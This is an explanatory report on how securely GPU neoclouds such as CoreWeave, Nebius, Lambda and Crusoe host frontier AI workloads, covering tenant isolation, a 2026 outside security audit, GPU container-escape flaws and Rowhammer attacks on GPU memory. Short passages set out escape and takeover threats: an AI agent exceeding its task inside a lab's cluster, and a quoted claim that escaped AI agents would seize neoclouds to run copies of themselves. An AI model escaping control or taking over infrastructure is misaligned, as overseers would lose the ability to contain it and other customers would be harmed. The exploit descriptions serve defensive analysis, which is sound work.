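# How secure GPU neoclouds are as hosts for frontier AI

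## What GPU neoclouds are and what a lab entrusts to them

A GPU neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models. CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe are among the best known. Their customers include frontier labs such as OpenAI and Meta, which train the most capable models. A lab that rents this way keeps its models, code and passwords on machines that another company owns, repairs and can switch off.

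*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the word "neocloud" to October 2024. It tracks 209 providers, including the hyperscalers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and, in most lists, Oracle. Fortune (2026) describes neoclouds as competitors of the hyperscalers, which they are for GPU rental. But a hyperscaler also sells hundreds of other services, from databases to email, to millions of customers who have no reason to trust one another, so it had to isolate customers from each other long before the AI boom. A neocloud sells mostly GPU capacity, often in very large blocks to a few buyers. Hyperscalers pay for data centers out of operating cash. Neoclouds rely on lenders and increasingly on their own customers, as Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating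 Cash Flow* (2026) describes.

Hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds, as Microsoft does from Nebius, so a company that signs with a hyperscaler may still have its work run on a neocloud's machines.

### Rental forms and administrator rights

Anyone with administrator rights on a computer ("root" on Linux) can read nearly everything on it and change its software. How the provider and the customer divide these rights in a rented cluster depends on what the customer rents.

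The smallest unit commonly rented is a single virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. A software layer called the hypervisor isolates it from other VMs on the same physical server. The customer, or tenant, has administrator rights inside the VM and can install anything there. The provider administers everything underneath, and whoever controls the hypervisor can ordinarily read the VM's memory. Some services instead rent out containers, which are packaged programs that run separately but share the host's operating-system kernel, so they are less strongly isolated from each other than VMs are.

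Customers who train across many servers often take a managed cluster, where the provider also runs the software that assigns work to the servers. Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, queues jobs and assigns servers to them. Kubernetes starts containers across a group of machines and restarts them when they fail. According to *CoreWeave*, SemiAnalysis's review of the company by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, CoreWeave offers managed Kubernetes, Slurm running on top of Kubernetes, and servers with no managed scheduler. The tenant of a managed cluster administers users, jobs and data. The provider keeps the control servers and usually has considerable control over the operating system on each GPU server. The exact division varies, and customers contest it. The review reports complaints that CoreWeave by default withholds systemd, the standard Linux program for running background services, and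 many profiling tools.

A dedicated bare-metal cluster is a set of whole physical servers with no provider software layer between the tenant and the hardware. The tenant has root on the machines and can run its own scheduler, but the provider still controls the management controllers, the network and physical access to the building.

| Rental form | What the tenant administers | What the provider administers |
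|---|---|---|
| Single VM | The VM's operating system and everything in it | Hypervisor, physical server, management controller, networks, storage |
| Managed Kubernetes or Slurm cluster | Users, jobs, containers and data; sometimes the servers' operating system | Control servers, usually the servers' operating system, and all the hardware below it |
| Dedicated bare-metal cluster | The operating system of every server, often the scheduler | Management controllers, network cards that enforce isolation, switches, provisioning software |

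Managed clusters can run on bare metal or on VMs, depending on the provider. CoreWeave runs its managed clusters on bare metal, including the control servers. Nebius and Crusoe also rent out whole GPU servers, but they run their managed clusters on VMs because VMs start and stop faster and make storage and network separation easier. A hypervisor is a natural place for a provider to enforce its rules. Without one, the provider has to enforce them elsewhere, usually in the network card.

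### Inside a rented cluster

In Nvidia's standard design, a GPU server holds eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory and fast local drives. The newer NVL72 system links 72 GPUs in one rack, with four in each server. CoreWeave avoids putting two customers on the same server, which has little effect on its business because nearly all its customers want whole machines anyway. Keeping customers separate is harder for providers that rent out GPUs one at a time.

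Each server's board has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can start, monitor and reflash the server even when the server is switched off. Technicians use it to revive a hung machine remotely. An intruder who controls it can tamper with the firmware that runs before any operating system loads. According to Nanos and colleagues, some neoclouds give customers direct access to the BMC. CoreWeave disables the links between a server's operating system and its BMC, and stops BMCs from reaching one another. It gives very large customers access through a gateway that reaches only the BMCs of their own servers.

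Many providers also fit servers with a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. CoreWeave uses an Nvidia DPU in every server to build each tenant's private network, encrypt traffic and translate addresses, which a hypervisor would otherwise do. A tenant with root on the server still can't change the network rules, because they run on the DPU, which is a separate computer.

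Two networks connect the servers. The frontend network is ordinary Ethernet, which carries logins and incoming data and connects the servers to the internet. The backend network carries traffic between GPUs. Training splits a model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. To make this fast enough, network cards write directly into another server's memory without involving that server's operating system. Access to the backend network is therefore a security privilege in itself. If the backend network runs on InfiniBand, a network technology built for supercomputers, the provider separates tenants with partition keys, which are hardware-enforced labels much like Ethernet's virtual networks.

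Neoclouds usually keep datasets and saved models in a shared file system or object store, and working copies on local drives. CoreWeave's caching system spreads data over the local drives of every GPU server, so a job can start without anyone first copying its files by hand. Pieces of a lab's model can therefore be on many drives at once, as well as in the central store.

Provisioning software installs, repairs and reassigns servers. It runs constantly because large clusters break often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on about 16,000 GPUs, the job was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Only 47 of those interruptions were planned upgrades, which leaves nearly eight unplanned interruptions a day. Many of them would not take a server out of service, but some do, and in a rented cluster the provider's staff and software then handle a machine that recently held parts of the model. At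 CoreWeave, a server that goes for repair or moves between tenants restarts over the network from a clean state, and repaired machines wait in a queue for their next assignment. The servers in a lab's cluster can therefore change during a contract.

Monitoring software runs on the servers too. It collects temperatures, memory errors and network faults, and it launches test jobs on idle machines. CoreWeave wrote some of its own collectors because Nvidia's standard ones missed signs of failing hardware. Customers pay extra for this because they lose training time with every interruption. But it means that the provider's code runs on machines that hold the tenant's secrets, often with high privileges, and reports to systems the tenant doesn't control.

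### What a lab puts there, and who might come for it

The most valuable thing a lab entrusts to a neocloud is its model weights, the numbers a model has learned, because anyone who copies them has the model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on one drive. In public benchmarks, CoreWeave's cache delivers more than seven gigabytes a second to each GPU, fast enough for one GPU to read all the weights in under five minutes. Sending them out of the building over a ten-gigabit internet connection would take less than half an hour if nobody noticed and stopped the transfer.

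During training, a lab repeatedly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint holds the weights and the running values kept by the training algorithm. Adam, a common algorithm, keeps two such values per parameter. Someone who steals a checkpoint can continue training the model as well as use it.

Encrypting the drives protects both against somebody who walks off with a disk. It does much less against somebody who controls the running server, because the GPUs have to compute on the numbers unencrypted. (Hardware that encrypts GPU memory and data in transit narrows this gap.)

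The lab also entrusts the neocloud with its training data and its training code, which records methods a competitor would otherwise need months of experiments to find. A lab that serves a model to the public from the cluster also exposes its users' conversations. The provider may hold experiment logs as well. CoreWeave, for example, bought Weights & Biases, a widely used service for recording training runs, in 2025. The cluster also holds credentials, the passwords and access tokens that let jobs fetch code, open storage and reach other clouds. Someone who steals a token can get into any system it opens, which may include systems in the lab's own offices.

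The attackers who matter start from different places:

- Another tenant has a legitimate account, which costs a few dollars an hour. This attacker looks for a flaw in the walls, such as a container escape (a flaw that lets code inside a container take control of the machine), a badly configured network, or something a previous customer left behind on a reused server.
- An outsider has no account and comes in through services that face the internet, stolen logins, or software that the lab or the provider installs from elsewhere.
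- The provider itself is a threat mainly through its people: an employee, a contractor, or an intruder using an employee's account. Such a person may need no flaw at all, because the provider already holds the hypervisor, the BMCs and the drives. Many neoclouds add to their capacity with other companies' GPUs, and then those companies' staff belong on the list. CoreWeave is one of the few that does not, and it employs its data-center technicians directly.
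- A state can use any of these routes, with more patience and money than other attackers, and can compel a company under its own laws. RAND, a US research institute, reserves the top of its five-step scale for protecting weights, SL5, for defenses that hold against the most capable states.
- An AI agent acting on its own starts inside the lab's own part of the cluster. Labs let models run commands there, with real credentials, to write code and run experiments. If such an agent goes beyond its task, the walls have to hold from the inside, keeping it away from the BMC, the provider's control servers and other customers.

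A lab also has to think about its own people. Nanos and colleagues observe that even a customer who rents an entire data center takes on interns, consultants and academic partners, and wants to isolate groups of users who share the same hardware. A dedicated cluster removes other customers from the hardware but leaves most of the other problems.

### Four providers

CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and switched to renting out its GPUs when that looked like the better business. It is now the largest of the four. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, and it expects $13 billion to $13.3 billion for all of 2026 (Wheatley, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, 2026). At the end of September, its running data centers could use more than 1.7 gigawatts of electricity, double the figure at the start of the year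 (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026). It has contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts. OpenAI and Meta are major customers.

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is what remained of the Dutch parent company of Yandex, the Russian search engine, after the parent sold its Russian businesses in 2024. Its third-quarter revenue rose 571% in a year to $981 million, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026). Nebius has contracts for four gigawatts of power, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report that warns against treating this figure as what its data centers will draw. That is nearly as much power as CoreWeave has contracted, but Nebius has only about a quarter of CoreWeave's revenue, so most of its capacity has yet to be built.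 Some of its sites belong to other companies. Its large customers are Microsoft and Meta, which have multi-year contracts, according to TechInformed.

Crusoe started in 2018 by mining Bitcoin in small data centers beside oil wells, powered by gas that the wells would otherwise have flared off. It has since left mining and builds very large AI campuses. The best known is in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI gets its capacity through Oracle, so the builder, the cloud provider and the lab are three different companies.

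Lambda, founded in 2012, sold workstations and servers for machine learning before it rented them out. In November 2025 it announced a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft. That month, Nanos and colleagues rated Lambda Silver and Crusoe one step higher, at Gold.

### What counts as security maturity

Those ratings are a poor guide to security because they rank clouds relative to one another on ten criteria, including price, storage and ease of use, and security is only one of the ten. CoreWeave is the only provider in the top tier, Platinum, while AWS and Google share Silver with Lambda, yet few security engineers would conclude that Lambda isolates its customers as well as AWS does. For security, SemiAnalysis asked for an outside auditor's attestation, compliance for selling abroad, separation of tenants on the backend network, and current drivers and firmware. These are sensible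 requests, but a provider could satisfy all of them and still have serious weaknesses.

A provider's security is mature to the extent that the provider has built controls into its systems, maintains them as it grows, and lets outsiders check them.

The first condition distinguishes controls already in place from those only announced. SemiAnalysis credits CoreWeave with a long list of protections and calls it the only neocloud with a "hyperscaler mentality", but some of those protections were not yet in place when the review appeared. For instance, CoreWeave was still moving its customer images to a hardened base.

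Upkeep is harder to see. A provider has to keep its settings correct as it adds many thousands of servers, installed by different teams in different buildings, and after each repair and firmware update. CoreWeave doubled its running capacity in nine months. SemiAnalysis's hands-on tests last about five days, which is long enough to find a misconfigured cluster but too short to show whether a provider patches on time all year.

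Outside checks differ greatly in what they reveal. They can be an auditor's certificate, a paid attempt to break in, a customer's own inspection, or cryptographic proof from the hardware of which firmware it is running. Much of the public detail on CoreWeave's internals, such as how it records staff sessions or verifies firmware, describes things a customer cannot see from inside a rented cluster. It is best read as an account of how the company has designed its security, and it is fairly detailed by industry standards.

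Neoclouds and hyperscalers can differ in how they separate customers on servers and on shared networks, storage and monitoring systems. They can also differ in what remains on a server when it passes from one customer to the next, which security hardware they install, how many security staff they have, how fast they patch, what their security certifications cover, and how much they disclose after an incident.

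## What outside testers found at GPU clouds in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed public tests of neocloud security come from SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the ClusterMAX ratings. In 2025, it rated 26 providers in March and, as Nanos and colleagues reported, 84 in a second round in August and September, but its security tests did little more than check whether providers kept their software up to date. In 2026, it began trying to break through the isolation between customers. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) published the results in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* on August 30, about three weeks before that year's ratings. They said they did not want to wait because AI companies were publishing many newly found flaws, and freely downloadable models had made it easy to turn a published description into a working attack.

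### How the testers worked

The testing ran from April to July 2026. The testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth, and looked more briefly at many more companies that rent out only single-GPU VMs or bare metal. The providers supplied the clusters for the testing, and the testers had roughly the same access as an ordinary customer. They also interviewed providers and their users about things a customer cannot see, such as how a provider manages its firmware.

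The testers looked only for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. They mostly compared an installed program's version number with the oldest version known to be safe, or checked whether a setting was correct. Sometimes they also built a working demonstration of a flaw. Anthropic's models refused to help build these, and OpenAI's helped for a while before refusing too. The testers therefore wrote most of the code by hand or with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An attacker would have had the same public descriptions and models, so the audit gives a reasonable estimate of what a competent stranger with a rented account could have done in mid-2026. A state's hackers would have more resources, including unpublished flaws.

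For the most serious attack, the provider gave the testers a second tenant, and they broke into it from their first. This let them show a complete takeover without entering a real customer's systems.

### What they got into

Nanos and colleagues report four kinds of result:

- They saw information about other tenants. The causes included server management networks that the provider had left open, wrongly configured InfiniBand keys, and shared monitoring dashboards.
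- At several providers they escaped from a container and gained root on the machine underneath.
- They read data across tenants, including at services that run AI models for the public.
- At one provider, several weaknesses together let them run their own code in another tenant, which amounts to taking it over. They built one working version of this attack in an afternoon.

The article's summary also lists escapes from VMs, but the container escapes that Nanos and colleagues describe ended inside a VM, where the testers stopped. They give this as an example of good design because the VM was a second barrier that remained after the container had failed. They define a bad design as one in which a single mistake, such as a missed update or a wrong setting, immediately exposes one tenant to another. Every provider will miss an update at some point, so the number of barriers matters at least as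 much as the condition of any one of them.

The exposed information belonged to banks, telecom companies, universities, research institutions and AI labs, and in one case to the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. The testers saw the agency's information in a monitoring system that the provider's customers shared. Such a system records how busy each customer's GPUs are, what its projects are called and how full its file systems are. That would help someone planning an attack, but it is far less than access to the agency's files, and Nanos and colleagues do not report seeing any customer's model weights. The container escapes and the takeover are more worrying for a lab, because an attacker who runs code on a server that holds the lab's weights can usually read them.

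The provider involved in the intelligence agency's case fixed the problem within a week, and the testers confirmed the fix. The provider with the takeover made its repair only after the testers had written detailed instructions and followed up several times over a few months. The repair mainly meant upgrading one program and using it as its makers recommend. Nanos and colleagues gave every provider 90 days and say that all met the deadline, but for some repairs they relied on the provider's written assurance.

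### Software versions at Azure and a Bronze provider

The audit gives results for named companies only in comparisons of installed software. One compares CoreWeave with Microsoft Azure, which SemiAnalysis rated Gold at the time, one tier below CoreWeave. Azure failed the check on Nvidia's GPU driver, the program an operating system uses to control the chips. Its driver was older than the minimum version that Nanos and colleagues derive from the manufacturers' security bulletins.

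Azure did much better against an unnamed provider with a Bronze rating, the lowest tier that SemiAnalysis recommends. The comparison covered CUDA (Nvidia's software for running computations on GPUs), runc (which starts containers), Docker (which manages them) and the firmware of the network cards. Azure passed on all four, while the Bronze provider failed on every one. The Bronze provider's version of Docker was in the range affected by a serious flaw that can let a malicious container run code as root on the host.

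So hyperscalers are not ahead on every check, although this example covers only one hyperscaler and one component. An old driver is also less dangerous at Azure than at a provider that puts several customers' containers on the same server. Azure rents out its GPUs in VMs with the driver inside, so an attacker who exploited the driver would still have to get through the hypervisor to reach other customers. The customer's own data inside the VM would still be at risk.

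Results differed within Azure as well. Its Kubernetes service had acceptable versions of runc and Nvidia's container software at the time of the audit, but the driver was too old in the Slurm and Kubernetes environment the testers used. A lab can't assume that one Azure service is as current as another.

Version checks are also crude. SemiAnalysis updates its list of minimum versions daily, so a provider can pass one day and fail the next without changing anything. A "fail" can mean that a provider is a week late or that it has stopped patching. The provider where the testers achieved the takeover had stopped patching, and everything installed on its cluster was at least two years out of date.

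### How providers responded

Some providers did not answer, some answered slowly, and some were, in the testers' words, "directly confrontational". In those cases Nanos and colleagues told the provider's investors and its current and prospective customers about their findings. They say this always ended well for everyone, but add that this is their own view. This is an unusually forceful way to disclose a flaw. Most security researchers who get no answer from a company set a deadline and then publish, but SemiAnalysis had direct access to the provider's customers and investors.

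One provider had left out a key that stops a rogue server from changing the settings of network devices. It said it had skipped this step, part of its normal preparation for production, in its rush to get the cluster to SemiAnalysis for testing. If so, its paying customers may have been better protected. But customers are usually in a hurry for machines too, so they might also receive a cluster before its security settings are finished.

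In another dispute, a provider's marketing team asked SemiAnalysis twice in April 2026 to remove or rephrase a sentence in a ratings update. The sentence mentioned how many network endpoints SemiAnalysis's testers could see at the provider. The team said it could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the month of the test from December to November. The finding was accurate for the time of the test, though the provider had a point, since readers in 2026 were learning about a hole it said it had already closed. Even so, customers choosing a provider have good reason to want to know about it.

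Providers care about the wording of these reports because they use them to sell. After SemiAnalysis gave CoreWeave its top rating in 2025, the company published an announcement listing "industry-leading compliance and protection" among the findings. Nobody has as strong an incentive to publicize a bad result, and the August article doesn't name the providers that failed, so none of them has had to respond publicly.

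### How much weight the audit can bear

The audit's biggest drawback for a lab choosing a provider is that it doesn't name the companies with the flaws. They could be CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda or Crusoe, or companies that no frontier lab would consider. Later ratings don't identify them either. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) raised Nebius to Platinum and dropped Crusoe to Bronze, but Crusoe may have been downgraded for reasons unrelated to security.

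Nanos and colleagues give no count to support the word "most" in the August title. They report flaws at "multiple providers" or "at least one", but never say how many of the 25 had a given flaw. The takeover happened at one provider, which is 4% of those tested in depth. The true share could be higher, because the testers seem to have investigated further where something already looked wrong. They checked the settings of DPUs, the network cards that enforce isolation, at only a handful of providers, and found at least one server with a wrong setting.

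The 25 providers are about 8% of the 323 that SemiAnalysis tracked by September 2026, and they aren't a random sample, because all 25 had agreed to lend a cluster. That probably leaves out the most careless companies, and the rest had time to tidy up. Both effects would make the industry look more secure than it is. But the rushed cluster with the missing key shows that test clusters can also make it look less secure.

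The audit is even less informative about hyperscalers. Azure appears by name only in the version checks, and AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle do not appear in the results. Nanos and colleagues don't say whether they tried the same escapes and network probes on hyperscalers. The serious cases all involve neoclouds partly because of where the testers looked. Hyperscalers do get a lot of scrutiny from outside researchers. They publish rules for people who want to look for flaws, and Azure and Google Cloud pay six-figure sums for the worst ones. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays such bounties.

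Unlike the testers, frontier labs usually rent whole bare-metal clusters and, according to Nanos and colleagues, generally give the provider's staff no more than read-only access to their systems. A lab that has servers to itself does not need to worry about another tenant's container on the same machine. But it may still share a backend network, a monitoring system and management networks with other tenants, and the testers found mistakes in all of these. AI labs were among the customers whose information the testers could see.

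SemiAnalysis, which did the testing, sells research and consulting to this industry and its investors, and part of the August article is for paying subscribers. According to Scott (2026), in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*, the firm's founder, Dylan Patel, has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, a provider that the firm rates. SemiAnalysis therefore gains from an alarming headline and could be tempted to go easier on some companies than on others.

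The findings are harder to doubt than the headline, because they rest on published flaws and any customer can rerun many of the checks with a free tool that the firm released. The article also reports a result that goes against the firm's commercial interest in alarm. The team had expected AI to have caused a jump in the number of reported software flaws, but found no clear change in most of its statistics. Three months later, the same lead author was much more alarmed. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) wrote that the world was sleepwalking through the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity, and that neoclouds had become targets. That article promotes the firm's paid research, but it also followed several weeks of breaches at AI companies, which are a good reason to change one's mind.

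### Voices from outside SemiAnalysis

Nobody else seems to have published a comparable test. The research firm Omdia audited 50 neoclouds in 2026 and concluded that many were not ready for the networking demands of AI, but it assessed network capacity and resilience and did not try to break in. *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds* (Gladney, 2026), presented at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, described the spread of neoclouds as a growing problem for the people who have to secure them. Companies feel pressure to adopt these platforms, which often offer few services beyond the GPUs. This practitioner's judgment broadly agrees with the audit.

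Other warnings originate with SemiAnalysis. Nanos repeated his warning in an interview with theCUBE, a technology broadcaster. On September 1, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on X that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that AI agents which escape control will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. Nanos and colleagues present his post as a reaction to their August article. Sutskever is a neocloud customer and may well know more than he wrote, but he gave no evidence in the post.

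Patrick Wendell, who co-founded the data software company Databricks, is a more independent witness who judged neoclouds as a possible buyer. In November 2026 he wrote on X that some "top" neoclouds he had talked to did not grasp the basics of keeping tenants apart or of physically securing a data center. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that he evaluated several leading providers and would trust only one with his customers' work. His evidence comes from conversations, and a provider's sales staff may understand less than its engineers. He named no companies and published no criteria. But Databricks would answer to its own customers for a bad choice, and buyers can often ask questions that a tester with an ordinary account cannot. His complaint about physical security is also new, since the SemiAnalysis testers worked remotely through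 a customer's login and had little chance to assess it.

Prior suggests that the one trusted provider is Nebius, which had told its shareholders that Databricks chose its cloud. That is plausible but far from certain. Nebius described the work as "demanding AI R&D workloads", whereas Wendell was talking about customers' workloads, for which a careful company would set a higher standard.

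## Separating customers who share servers

The container escapes and the takeover in SemiAnalysis's audit were possible because several customers' programs ran on the same machines. Providers divide machines between customers in four main ways, which differ in how much the customers still share.

The weakest form of separation is the Kubernetes namespace, a named compartment inside one cluster. Kubernetes uses namespaces to control what each user can see and change. But all the customers' containers still share one control plane: the program that accepts commands, the database that holds the cluster's state, and the scheduler that picks a server for each job. By default, any container in the cluster can also send network traffic to any other. The provider has to block this with a default-deny network policy and then allow only the connections each customer needs. A forgotten rule or an overly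 broad permission can expose one customer to another even if all the software is up to date.

Containers add a barrier inside the operating system. The Linux kernel shows each container its own files and processes and limits the memory and processor time it can use. But one exploitable flaw in the shared kernel, Nvidia's driver or the software that starts containers can give an attacker control of the whole server, including other customers' containers.

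Each VM has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel controls only that VM and needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to get further. This protects customers from each other only if the provider puts one customer in each VM. Hypervisors can be broken too. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for unpublished flaws, Nguyen Hoang Thach of the Singapore firm STARLabs broke VMware's ESXi hypervisor in May 2026 and ran code across tenants, according to the Zero Day Initiative (2026), which runs the contest. The prize was $200,000, four times what the same contest paid for breaking Nvidia's container software. Prizes are only a rough guide to difficulty, since the organizers also set them by how much they want a given flaw.

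The strongest of the four gives each customer whole physical servers. An attacker then has no code running on the victim's machine, so they have to get in through the network, the storage or the provider's management systems, or leave something behind on a server before the victim receives it.

| Division | What customers still share | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes namespaces on shared servers | Control plane, servers, kernel, GPU driver, often the network | One wrong setting or one container escape |
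| Separate containers on a shared server | Server, kernel, GPU driver, container software | One container escape |
| One VM per customer on a shared server | Physical server and hypervisor | One hypervisor flaw, plus a container escape if the customer gets only a container inside the VM |
| Whole servers per customer | Networks, storage, management systems | A flaw in one of those systems, or tampering that survives from an earlier customer |

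Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design to separate customers on shared hardware only with VMs, though less serious than relying only on containers. Even two barriers help less than they seem to if both depend on regular patching, because a provider that doesn't patch will have an old kernel, an old driver and old container software all at once.

### Why GPU containers are weaker than ordinary ones

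Unlike an ordinary container, one that uses a GPU needs access to the host's chips and Nvidia files that match the host's driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies both. Each time a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host and works on the container's files before the usual restrictions are fully in force. Those files come from the container image, so an attacker could control them at a service that runs customers' own images.

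The cloud security company Wiz found a serious flaw of this kind in 2024, recorded as CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit first listed certain library files in the image and then attached them to the container one at a time. Wiz built an image in which attaching the first item changed what the second one pointed to, so the toolkit attached the host's entire file system instead of a library. The container could not change these files, but it could still reach the channel through which the host receives commands to start containers. Wiz used this channel to start a new container with full privileges.

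*Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments* (Apostol, 2024) reports that Wiz disclosed the flaw to Nvidia on September 1, 2024, and that Nvidia released a patch that month. Nvidia's security team then noticed that an attacker could get around the patch, and the company issued another in version 1.17.4 of the toolkit. A provider that updated immediately in September 2024 was therefore still exposed for months. Wiz found the flaw at several cloud providers, and at some of them Wiz could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more strongly, although on some systems the last step of the attack needed changes.

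The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was much easier to exploit. The toolkit's privileged program inherited settings from the container image, and one of those settings can make a Linux program load extra code when it starts. If an attacker put code in the image and named it in that setting, the host would run it as root. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a three-line image definition that does this. Wiz reported the flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025, and Nvidia published a fix, version 1.17.8, on July 15. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 for the flaw.

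Either attack can reach a server that isn't exposed to the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image. Another tenant can upload such an image, or a developer can download a public image that someone has tampered with.

### What still worked in 2026

When SemiAnalysis began its tests in April 2026, the fix for CVE-2025-23266 had been available for nine months. Nanos and colleagues still used the vulnerability to escape from containers at multiple providers, including on a single-GPU machine rented through a provider's website. Each time they stopped at the VM underneath, so the tests did not measure how well those hypervisors would have resisted an attack. If several customers' containers shared the VM, the escape gave the attacker access to all of those containers, whereas in a single customer's VM it only gave control of a machine that the customer was already paying for.

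Installing that patch doesn't protect a provider from later flaws. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that on the contest's first day, a researcher from IBM known as chompie won $50,000 for breaking the toolkit again with a single bug. Another team tried and ran out of time. CVE-2026-24260, made public on July 1, affects versions up to 1.19.0. It is a flaw in how the toolkit checks something and then uses it a moment later, the same general mistake as in 2024. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* scores it 8.5 and rates the attack as hard to carry out. Amazon, the largest hyperscaler, released the corrected package for its own version of Linux on July 20, according to Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), so anyone who relied on that package had a publicly known flaw for nearly three weeks.

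The GPU driver is the other weak point. Nvidia fixed 14 flaws in its drivers and related software in May 2026, the worst with a severity score of 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for US researchers, told its members to patch multi-user machines first. The same round of fixes covered Nvidia's Virtual GPU Manager, which runs beside the hypervisor and splits one GPU among several VMs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* records a flaw in it that could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. So a VM is a weaker barrier when it has only a slice of a GPU. Providers that give each VM one or more whole GPUs don't need this software.

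Wiz concluded after the 2024 flaw, and repeated in 2025, that containers are not a strong security barrier and that a service with many customers needs at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. The record since then supports this, as someone has found a way through Nvidia's toolkit every year. Each time, providers that separate customers only by containers are exposed until they patch.

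### The cluster where one tenant could take over another

The provider in the audit's worst case ran outdated containers. It used vCluster, an open-source program that gives each customer what looks like a private Kubernetes cluster. Each customer gets a separate control plane, but the containers can run either on servers reserved for that customer ("private nodes") or on servers that all customers use ("shared nodes"). According to Nanos and colleagues, vCluster's makers tell providers in this business to choose private nodes. This provider used shared nodes and also shared parts of the control plane between customers.

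The testers first noticed that they could see the names of other customers' namespaces, the labels on the servers and how much hardware each one had. This isn't very damaging by itself, but it told them that they had neighbors. Then they found three more weaknesses:

- The software, all of it at least two years old, included Nvidia's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit and the driver.
- The default-deny network policy did not work, so containers of different customers could reach each other.
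- The kubelet, the agent that starts and stops containers on each Kubernetes server, had a public internet address on every machine.

Together these gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code there, and they used one for the takeover.

No single repair would have prevented this. Updating the software would have closed the published vulnerabilities, including the container escapes, but customers' containers could still have connected to each other, and the kubelets would still have been on the internet. A working network policy would have blocked direct traffic between customers, but it would not have stopped an attacker who escaped from a container onto a server that customers shared. Taking the kubelets off the public internet would have removed only one way in.

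Private nodes, which run only one customer's containers, would have helped the most. A container escape would have led to a machine with no other customers on it, and the kubelet there would have controlled only that customer's containers. The provider would still have needed to separate the networks, but most of its other mistakes would no longer have endangered other customers. The case is a good argument for settling the design first, because a provider can forget a patch or a rule far more easily than it can accidentally put two customers on a server reserved for one.

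One of the neighbors was a well-known inference provider, a company that runs openly available AI models and sells access to them. It sold directly and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many such companies. Its users had no contract with the neocloud and probably didn't know which one it was. Nanos and colleagues say that anyone on the cluster could have read these users' data with a trivial exploit. The provider ran on the same infrastructure, with the same weaknesses, as the test tenant they took over, though they did not attack the provider itself.

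An attacker in that position could also have changed the model's answers, giving false information to people chatting with it. The harm could have been much worse for a programmer whose coding agent runs commands without asking, because the attacker could have put a command in an answer and the agent would have run it on the programmer's computer. A mistake by the neocloud could therefore have harmed its customers' customers.

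### Attacks that flip bits in GPU memory

The attacks described so far all exploit a mistake in software or settings. Another family exploits the memory chips, which store each bit as an electric charge in closely packed rows of cells. If a program reads some rows fast enough, charge leaks in the rows beside them and can flip bits the program never touched. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computers for over a decade.

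Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, on a GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation card. Their attack, GPUHammer, applies where two users take turns on the same GPU. By flipping one bit in a victim's neural network, they cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. *GPUBreach* (2026) flipped bits in the tables that record which part of GPU memory belongs to whom. This let the attacker read and write all of the GPU's memory, steal data, and then gain root on the host, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is a hardware feature that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach.

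Nvidia's advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. That stopped all the early attacks, because they flipped so few bits that two almost never fell in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) flipped far more by reading the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows that distract the chip's built-in defense. GPUHammer had flipped 16 bits per gigabyte on the A6000. GPUThor flipped about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same model with ECC off, and about 378,000 on the smaller A5000. Across four types of card, it caused two flips in one block in 387 places and three flips in one block in two places. ECC can miss three flips altogether.

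With ECC on, the attack still gained root on the machine with the A6000. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. One version used a triple flip that ECC failed to detect, and it worked with the IOMMU on. The other used double flips, which ECC does detect, but the GPU takes about ten milliseconds to stop the program, and the attack needs less than one. This version requires the IOMMU to be off, which is common on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux.

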